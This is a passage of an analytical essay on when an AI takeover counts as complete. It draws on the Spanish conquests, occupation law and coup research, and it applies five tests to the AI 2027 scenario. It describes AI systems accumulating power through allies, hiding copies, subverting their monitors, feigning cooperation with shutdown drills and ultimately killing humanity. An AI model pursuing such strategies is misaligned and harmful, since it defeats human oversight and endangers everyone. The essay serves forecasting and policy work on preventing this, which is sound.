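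The success of both expeditions doesn't show that the conquerors had a decisive advantage, because even if each had only an even chance, both would have succeeded a quarter of the time. The premise that they weren't resupplied is also wrong for Mexico, since Cortés absorbed the force sent to arrest him. JoshuaFox is right that diplomacy counts as part of an advantage, because Bostrom's definition includes "other advantages" besides technology. But an alliance that Cortés had not yet made in 1519 was at most an advantage he might gain later.

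A third reader pointed out that far more than a few hundred people had fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo replied several years later that this was the wrong way to look at it, because an AI would have local help too. He thought its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which took the AI's strategic advice, and "when the dust settles, somehow the AGI [artificial general intelligence] is in charge".

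### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

Kokotajlo says his 2020 essay probably came from JoshuaFox's comment. He was arguing against a simple picture of takeover that he had met in conversation, which he describes in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In this picture, an AI starts in a laboratory with very little money, so it would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

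Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples. They had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew very little about the places they were invading and were busy fighting each other. Their technology was better, but not overwhelmingly. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, they mostly fought with swords, and many of them exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. He guesses that they would have lacked the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic skill, which came from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, whereas the Incas had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro.

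His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out in 1506 to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that he had completed the plan by 1513. Holding a port from the sea is also a much smaller task than ruling an empire.

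In the talk, Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. Whoever is taking over presents themselves as a leader others can agree on and defeats rival leaders one at a time, gaining allies from each victory for the next battle.

The odds in such a process differ from those in a single contest of strength. Suppose an army of 1,000 must win seven battles in a row, has a 90% chance in each, and doubles in size after every victory. At the start, its chance of winning all seven is about 48%. After one victory, the chance is 53%, although the army has only 2,000 men. When one battle is left, the army numbers 64,000 and the chance is 90%, so victory is still not certain. Anyone who waits for the army to outnumber the whole region will recognize the danger very late.

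In the discussion of the talk, Kokotajlo gave up part of his explanation. He had imagined a multiplier between strength on paper and strength in reality to explain why the conquistadors, whom he would have expected to beat forces ten times their size, beat empires some ten thousand times their size. A commenter objected that if each conquest helps with the next, the final size of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the original advantage. Similarly, the richest people are not a million times cleverer or luckier than everyone else. Kokotajlo agreed that his multiplier was "a non-starter".

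### Disease, civil war and allies

The most common objection to the essay was about disease. Matthew Barnett and another reader argued that epidemics had done much more than Spanish cunning to bring the empires down. Kokotajlo first accepted part of this and added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. After reading what he calls three giant history books, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

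In between, he had replied that disease had not helped Afonso, so it could not be necessary for this kind of success. He had also argued that even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90%, a force that would otherwise have been outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett thought that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its power, since few people are left to give or carry out orders.

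Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, with the force sent to arrest Cortés. Most of the population collapse came after the conquest, so the 90% figure describes Mexico much later in the century, not at the fall of Tenochtitlan. But Cortés lost within eight months whatever he had gained before the epidemic, and he took the city for good only after smallpox had killed many of its defenders, including the emperor who succeeded Moctezuma. Disease also killed many of Cortés's allies. In Peru an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and his death led to the civil war that Pizarro found. Kokotajlo is right that disease doesn't explain everything, but he withdrew his caveat too quickly, because both empires were already in serious trouble when the Spaniards won.

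The role of indigenous allies is a harder problem for him. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) says it is misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires. Stefan Rinke, in one of those books, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamericans, some of whom joined the Spaniards for their own political reasons. If so, one large coalition defeated another, which doesn't require an extraordinary explanation.

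Kokotajlo can answer that the Spaniards still ended up in power. Whether this helps him depends on who directed the coalition, and historians disagree sharply about that. In Cañizares-Esguerra's summary of Restall, Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to Tenochtitlan and planned a massacre at Cholula on the way, to punish the city for leaving their alliance. On this account, Cortés was a mediocrity whose captains made the key decisions. Grunberg thinks that Cortés consulted his captains but decided for himself, and that he quickly understood how much resentment the Mexica had created and based a policy of alliances on it.

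If Grunberg is right, Mexico is a real case of a small party using the strength of others, as Kokotajlo expects a clever AI to do. On Restall's account, the Spaniards were for some time junior partners in other people's war, and came to dominate through decades of immigration, epidemics and pressure on their former allies. An AI takeover that followed this pattern would still be worrying, but it would be closer to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to a brilliant campaign.

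Some allies fared better than others. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards betrayed them and broke their treaties. Dyck reports Rinke's finding that some Nahuatl-speaking peoples' lives improved, at least for a while. The Tlaxcalans had supplied a large part of the winning army, and the Spaniards were one of its smallest contingents. Yet according to the Benson Latin American Collection's *Invasion of Mexico*, the Tlaxcalans later sent the Spanish crown a painted record of their help in the war and asked for an exemption from tribute.

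### Restall's "myth of completion"

The dates 1521 and 1533 come largely from people who had a reason to declare the conquests complete. Grunberg explains that conquistadors normally worked under contracts in which they supplied the money and men and the crown shared any profits. A captain could expect rewards for reporting a finished conquest, but had to ask the crown to wait if he reported that the war was still going on.

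Restall calls the resulting belief the "myth of completion" in his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Far Outliers' *Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (2012) reprints several pages of his case. Some peoples never submitted to Spain. The Araucanians of Chile were still fighting in the nineteenth century, by then against the Chilean republic. In 1847 the Maya of Yucatan pushed the frontier back to where it had been three hundred years before, and independent Maya states survived there into the early twentieth century. The colonial peace was partly an illusion, since local revolts were common but small enough for Spaniards to dismiss. Most native people still lived in their own communities under their own elders, who often defended them successfully in Spanish courts.

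Calling a war a "revolt" can imply that the conquest was already complete, which Restall denies. SuperSummary's study guide *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* makes this point about the "Great Maya Revolt" in Yucatan, a name that implies a rebellion against a legitimate government. Historians also call Manco's war in 1536 a revolt, because they count Peru as conquered in 1533. Someone who thought the conquest was still going on would call it a counterattack.

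*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a 2004 review in Times Higher Education, accused Restall of setting up straw men, because earlier historians had already dissected much of what he attacked. This criticism concerns his originality and is no reason to return to the old dates for the conquests.

In his 2021 article, Restall says that the Spanish conquest of Mexico began, rather than ended, on 13 August 1521. He points to another 26 years of campaigns in and around the former empire, and would date "the conquest period" from 1517 to 1547 if he had to choose. Grunberg, who disagrees with him about much else, gives an even longer period, from about 1516 to 1568 or 1573. In 1573 the Spanish crown replaced the word "conquest" with "discovery" in its official vocabulary, which Grunberg takes as a sign that the monarchy considered the conquest over.

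The Mexica were defeated in 1521, but that date is too early for Spanish control of Mexico. The date of 1533 is even less accurate for control of Peru, because the Spaniards had entered Cuzco only as partners of one Inca faction. Kokotajlo writes that Cortés "ruled the place" two years after invading Mexico, the kind of statement Restall objects to. For Peru, however, Kokotajlo dates the completion of Spanish dominance to 1572.

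Restall's standard can also be too strict. In his view, the conquest could never be complete from the native perspective while self-governing native communities existed. Yet he also says that Spaniards generally did not want to rule these communities directly. They wanted labour and food, which most of the communities supplied. A ruler who lets villages govern themselves because it suits him has not failed to control them. The wars in Chile and Vilcabamba are much better evidence of incomplete conquest, because Spain was trying to impose its will there and couldn't.

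The last independent Maya kingdom, that of the Itzas, lasted until 1697. It surrounded a lake in the forests of northern Guatemala, and its capital, Nojpeten, stood on an island in the lake. In *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom*, Grant Jones (1998) recounts how Spanish troops took the island on 13 March of that year, after more than two years of preparation and failed attempts to negotiate a surrender. Tenochtitlan had fallen more than 175 years earlier. For most of that time Spain could probably have assembled a large enough force, but the kingdom was remote and promised little wealth. After taking the capital, the Spanish struggled for years to control the surrounding forests, and in 1704 a Maya rebellion nearly recaptured Nojpeten.

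### What the conquests suggest about AI

William began his attempt in 1066 without a decisive advantage, and the conquests of Mexico and Peru show that a taker can even seem to be in charge before it has one. Suppose that Lantern, the freight system in the first section, has no cyberweapon that can disable the world's armies. It offers advice to a government that is losing a war. The government wins and gives Lantern more to do, and two neighbours ask for the same help. Lantern never finishes a weapon that lets it defeat everyone. Its strength comes from the people who find it useful, and it might gain a decisive advantage only when most of the fighting is over.

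The conquests are much weaker evidence of how likely such a takeover is. Kokotajlo denies in his essay that the conquistadors had many failures for every success, but when asked about failures after his talk, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. The successful expeditions also had wealthy, centralized empires to capture.

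Some conditions that helped the Spaniards have no obvious equivalent today. Atahualpa apparently knew nothing about the fall of Tenochtitlan eleven years earlier, whereas if an AI seized one government, the others would soon hear about it. The Tlaxcalans could see the Spaniards as one more foreign power to ally with, whereas a government might be slower to trust an AI that had already betrayed somebody. It might also trust an AI too much, however, because the AI had been helpful for years. But an AI might share Spain's ability to try again after a defeat, since hidden copies of it could survive, much as Spain could keep sending ships.

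A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk asked why nobody has ever conquered the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that large empires have trouble communicating over long distances and keeping their members loyal once there is no strong enemy left to unite them. Spain had both problems in Peru, where orders took months to arrive and Gonzalo Pizarro rebelled against the king. An AI might have much less trouble with either if its copies shared the same goals and could exchange messages in seconds. If the copies' goals diverged, or if the AI still depended on human allies, it could end up fighting its own copies or allies, as the Spaniards fought each other.

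## Tests for when a takeover is complete

Rules from law and political science are a good starting point for deciding when an AI takeover is complete, although they all go wrong in known ways. Lawyers need to decide when an occupation begins, because an army acquires duties towards the inhabitants that day. Political scientists who compare successful coups with failed ones need to decide whether each coup succeeded.

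### Occupied and annexed territory

Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, a set of rules for land warfare, territory is occupied "when it is actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". The occupation covers only the places where this authority "has been established and can be exercised". This rule determines when an army must start keeping order and looking after public health. Ferraro (2012), in *Determining the beginning and end of an occupation under international humanitarian law*, derives three conditions from Article 42. Foreign forces must be present without the local government's consent, they must be able to exercise authority in its place, and the local government must be unable to exercise its own authority.

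Article 42 is unclear about whether the army has to govern or only has to be able to. In the 2005 case on Uganda's troops in eastern Congo, the International Court of Justice looked for evidence that they had in fact replaced the Congolese government's authority with their own. Ferraro thinks this is too strict. Germany let the Danish government keep functioning after invading Denmark in 1940, so by the Court's standard Denmark might not have been occupied. An army could also escape its duties by refusing to govern.

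For Ferraro, an army occupies a country only if it has already invaded and subdued the government. Control of the air alone is not enough. Superior strength is not enough either, he says, because then any state that could invade its weaker neighbours would count as occupying them.

Some resistance is compatible with occupation. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that partisans had sometimes held parts of the countries Germany occupied, but that the Germans could have retaken those areas whenever they wanted. If an army needs major combat to retake an area, Ferraro doesn't count the area as occupied until the army has retaken it. *Occupation*, a chapter of a US Army manual, gives resistance more weight, treating an invasion as continuing in any place for as long as people there resist. Even with this guidance, Ferraro says it has been extremely difficult to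 date the start of the occupation of Iraq in 2003. The fighting continued while the troops advanced, and at first it was unclear whether they could exert authority over parts of the country.

An occupation is supposed to be temporary. Older international law dealt with permanent conquest through the doctrine of subjugation, which treatises such as Oppenheim's *International Law* (1912) describe. A victor that had conquered the enemy's territory and destroyed its forces could end the war without a treaty by annexing the territory.

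This doctrine is weak because a conqueror can declare annexation too early or not at all. Britain declared the Transvaal annexed in September 1900, but the Boers fought on until May 1902. In June 1945 the Allies assumed supreme authority over Germany, which had no army or government left, but expressly said they were not annexing it. International law has since stopped recognizing conquest as a way to acquire territory. An AI would have even less reason to declare annexation, unless it wanted people to know that it was in charge.

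### Coups and dead states

Political scientists who study coups need a rule they can apply to hundreds of cases. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat its chief executive. The attempt succeeds "if the perpetrators seize and hold power for at least seven days". By this test, the Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed, because they kept him from power for only three days.

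Powell and Thyne admit that a week is "somewhat arbitrary". They considered a rule by the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane, under which a coup succeeds if it installs a government of the conspirators' choosing. They thought it stronger in theory, but it requires knowing what the conspirators wanted, which is harder to establish than whether they held power for seven days. For example, the officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 organized elections and barred members of the military from standing, so they may have got what they wanted without choosing the next government.

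How long a group held power can depend on which event starts the count. In Burkina Faso, soldiers detained the president on 16 September 2015, announced the next day that they had dissolved the government, and returned him to power on 23 September. They held power for seven days counting from the detention, or six counting from the announcement.

The definition also leaves out some seizures of power that an AI takeover might resemble. Powell and Thyne removed 52 "self-coups" from earlier lists, cases in which a leader already in office illegally took more power. An AI that officials had lawfully put in charge of an army would be doing much the same if it then ignored the limits on its authority. However, the current version of Powell and Thyne's rule, on the website where they update the data, covers power held by the perpetrators "or their agents", which would include an AI that ruled through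 human officials.

A state can also disappear. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, studied how often this happens and why, and argued that states caught between two rivals are especially vulnerable. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, describe state death as "the formal loss of control over foreign policy". Fazal counts a state as dead only if another state takes over that control.

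A dataset can record a state's death only if it first listed the state as existing. For years before 1920, the standard list included only states with diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, which left out much of the world. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, explains that she added polities that had made treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with either country. Lemke, in *How States Die*, counts a state wherever state-like bodies control a populated territory, whether or not anyone recognizes them. He dates the death of Somalia to 1991, although no other state took over its foreign policy.

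The word "formal" is also a problem because it excludes indirect rule. After Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and installed a new government, Hungary kept its foreign ministry and its seat at the United Nations. Fazal's *State Death* (2007) credits an American-backed norm against conquest with making violent state death rare since 1945. If that is right, a modern conqueror has good reason to rule through somebody else, and a count of formal deaths will miss the conquest. State death can also be temporary, as Fazal discusses in a chapter called "Resurrection". Poland, which its neighbours had divided among themselves by 1795, was independent again in 1918.

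### Five tests for an AI takeover

These rules suggest several tests for an AI takeover, but annexation and the formal loss of control over foreign policy are of little use because an AI can take over without these formal steps.

Under the *sufficient capability* test, a takeover is complete when the AI could gain control if it tried. This makes Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage the endpoint. Occupation law rejects the equivalent test for armies, since an army does not occupy territory merely by being able to take it. Before an attempt, the evidence would be indirect, such as the AI's performance in trials, the number of robots it directs and the weapons it could reach. The AI would usually be in the best position to judge whether it could succeed. Its developers or an intelligence agency might work this out before an attempt, but everyone else would probably find out during one.

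Under the *first irreversible success* test, the takeover is complete once the AI has made a gain that its opponents can't undo, for instance by hiding copies of itself that nobody can find or by making an army unable to function without it. This is similar to the point of no return, except that a group can reach its point of no return without anyone gaining anything. Engineers or officials who try to remove the AI and fail are the most likely to notice. If nobody tries, the date may become clear only years later. Some irreversible gains also fall far short of a takeover, as when an AI has a hidden copy but no money or influence.

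Under the effective control test, the takeover is complete when the AI's decisions prevail wherever they conflict with a government's. Soldiers, officials and ordinary people could see this on the day it happened if the AI gave orders openly. If it worked through ministers who still seemed to be in charge, perhaps only those ministers could tell, and even they might believe they were following good advice.

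One test is whether any organized resistance could still reverse the takeover. A few holdouts don't matter, provided the AI could defeat them whenever it wanted. Outsiders would see the fighting die down, but the resisters could be hiding and preparing. Probably only the AI, and perhaps the resistance's leaders, would know enough about the strength of both sides to tell.

Under a durability test, a takeover is complete once the AI has stayed in control for a period fixed in advance, such as a month or five years. Any survivor could check this, but only after the period ends.

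### The tests applied to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group including Kokotajlo published in April 2025, is detailed enough to try these tests on. In its "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races against a Chinese rival, DeepCent. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders and the American president refuse, and AI systems take over. The time between events matters more here than the years, which shouldn't be taken too literally. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time of publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

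In October 2027 a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, an AI that some OpenBrain researchers suspect of working against them. Agent-4 then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but the humans could probably still "pull the plug", so it waits. By mid-2028 it has completely subverted the system that monitors it. It still needs permission for major decisions, and almost always gets it.

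In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate an end to an arms race between their countries. They persuade both governments to replace the two AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but really serves the two AIs. Late that year everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, and the AIs have captured political institutions too thoroughly for most people to resist. In early 2030 Consensus-1 is still asking for permission to build on land where people live. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

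| Test | Date in the race ending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First irreversible success | January 2028 | Inferred: the text calls December 2027 probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of control |
| Sufficient capability | Late 2029 | Stated: humans would be "completely overpowered" |
| Effective control | Late 2029 | Inferred from the captured institutions and from leaders who only go through the motions of leading |
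| No organized resistance able to reverse it | Mid-2030 | Inferred: the text dates the attack, after which drones kill the survivors |
| Durability, for five years | Late 2034 | Inferred by adding five years to the date for effective control; the AI still rules in 2035 |

The tests give dates that span almost seven years, or about two and a half years without the durability test. The scenario's heading "2030: Takeover" applies to the killing, which comes more than two years after people probably lost their last chance to prevent it.

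The AI has its first irreversible success well before it clearly has a decisive advantage. From January 2028 humans have no plausible way to regain control, but the AI might still have trouble winning an open fight, especially while China has a powerful AI of its own. This would make sense if the AI's early strength came mainly from the trust of people who had stopped looking for reasons to turn it off.

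Of the five tests, sufficient capability is the hardest to assign a date. If a reasonable chance of success is enough, the date could be December 2027, when a coup was already plausible. If the AI must also be able to do without human workers, the date is 2030, which Astral Codex Ten gives as the earliest year in which a misaligned AI could move against humans and survive. The uncertainty about this test is nearly as large as the gap between the first and fourth rows of the table.

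The original rules do much worse when applied literally to the scenario. Ferraro treats the absence of consent as essential to an occupation, but the American and Chinese governments both invite the AIs into their armies and factories, though a lawyer could argue that consent obtained by fraud is not consent. Powell and Thyne require an overt attempt, and there is none until the biological attack. Neither government formally hands its foreign policy to another state. All three rules would miss the period in 2028 and 2029 when humans lose control of almost everything that matters.

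AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the assumption that one company dominates and gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind. When several AIs compete, humans could lose control before any one AI gains it, so each test also has to specify whose control it is about.

### Gaining control and keeping it

The argument so far has treated capability and control as different kinds of thing. Bostrom's definition of a singleton makes this distinction harder to maintain, because both of the singleton's defining powers are abilities, one to prevent threats to its supremacy and the other to exert effective control. Even complete domination is partly a matter of what the ruler could do if challenged.

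In January 1989 the East German leader Erich Honecker said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in fifty or a hundred years if the reasons for it remained. His government collected the taxes, commanded the border guards and faced no organized resistance that looked able to remove it. But it had long depended on the Soviet Union's willingness to send troops, and Gorbachev was no longer willing. The Wall opened on 9 November. Hardly anyone could see in January that the government, though still in control, had lost the ability to stay in control.

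A more accurate contrast may be between the power to gain control and the power to keep it. The notation from the second section can express this if we add a group's starting situation. Let *W* be the set of outcomes in which the holder C rules, and let E(C, *s*) be the collection of sets of outcomes that C can force the outcome into from situation *s*.

C has the power to gain control if *W* ∈ E(C, *s*) when *s* is a situation in which C does not yet rule.

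C has the power to keep control if *W* ∈ E(C, *s*) when *s* is a situation in which C already rules.

The condition is the same in both cases, but the starting point differs, and that difference is large in practice. A ruler already has the treasury, the police and the power to appoint officers, so the heir to a secure throne can keep a country that he could never have conquered. A conqueror may be able to take a country but not keep it. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936 and Italy annexed Ethiopia within days, but Emperor Haile Selassie returned to the city exactly five years later, with British help. Italian rule had lasted far longer than Powell and Thyne's seven-day threshold.

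Control of the whole world might be easier to keep than control of a single country such as Ethiopia. Bostrom points out that a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, be invaded or lose people to emigration, but that a singleton faces none of these risks because there is nobody outside it. He thinks a singleton could be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies prevented challenges from inside.

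A test that requires an AI to hold power forever is hard to meet. A ruler with a constant 1% chance of losing power each year is more likely than not to have lost it after 69 years. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of never losing power is about 82%. An AI that kept getting better at protecting itself could therefore gain close to permanent control, and it would be most likely to lose power in the early decades.

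A reader commenting on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* wrote that the AIs gain direct control of resources when enough military power is on their side "to prevent others from taking the resources". Under this test, it wouldn't matter whether the AIs had seized the factories or people had handed them over.

A serious objection is that if control is only a capability, an AI that could take over whenever it liked already has control, and people govern themselves only because it lets them. The Danish government of 1940 was in roughly that position, and Ferraro counts Denmark as occupied. On this view, the takeover would be complete as soon as the AI had a decisive strategic advantage, and the later stages would be minor details.

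Sweden shows what is wrong with the objection. Germany could very probably have conquered Sweden in 1940 too, but it did not occupy it. When the Danish government refused German demands in August 1943, German troops already in the country imposed martial law within a day. To overrule the Swedish government, Germany would first have had to win a war. It might have lost, or decided the war wasn't worth fighting, and in the meantime Sweden could arm itself. A country that an opponent is able to conquer still has time and choices, which it largely loses once the opponent has control and can keep it.

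The objection is still partly right, because the difference is one of degree. Sweden let German soldiers travel across its territory by rail, so Germany's superiority got it some obedience without an invasion. If an AI has a weapon that everybody knows about and believes it will use, governments might obey on the first day, and the gap between having the advantage and having control could shrink to almost nothing. At the other extreme, Lantern, the imaginary freight system, can defeat every government in the summer of 2042, but no government has changed a decision because of it, since none of them knows. The world of late 2029 in the race ending is much more like Denmark, because the AI's drones and factories are already everywhere and it only has to stop asking for permission.

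### Choosing a test

Forecasters need a test that somebody can check. Two people who both accept the race ending in AI 2027 could give opposite answers to the question "Will AI take over by the end of 2028?", because one counts the first irreversible success as a takeover and the other counts effective control. Effective control for a fixed period is probably the best test for a public forecast. For example, the question might be whether, before 2035, there will be thirty days in a row on which no government can enforce a decision that an AI system opposes. This test still works badly for the worst outcomes, because nobody will be left to settle the question if the AI has killed everyone. Forecasters' track records will therefore be of little use for judging how well they predict takeovers of that kind.

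A policymaker who waits until an AI has effective control will be too late to act, and waiting until it has sufficient capability might be too late as well. The deadline for starting a response is the date of the AI's first irreversible success minus the time the response takes. In the race ending of AI 2027, a shutdown that took three months to organize would have to start by the beginning of October 2027 to be finished by the end of December. The public first hears of Agent-4 that October, from a leaked memo. The evidence against Agent-4 is still circumstantial then, and the company's leaders are worried that DeepCent is only two months behind.

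Since nobody can observe this date reliably in advance, a policymaker might do better to check regularly whether the AI can still be removed. A ministry could switch its system off for a day, without warning, and see whether the work continued and whether anyone found a way to delay the order. The ministry would learn much more from a failed drill than from a successful one, because an AI waiting for a better moment to resist would cooperate.

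A historian can wait before judging whether a takeover is complete, and will usually want to know when resistance became hopeless and whether the new order lasted. The historian also doesn't need to choose a single date. For example, William became king of England in 1066 and defeated the last serious rebels in 1071, while Tenochtitlan fell in 1521 and the wars around it went on until 1547.
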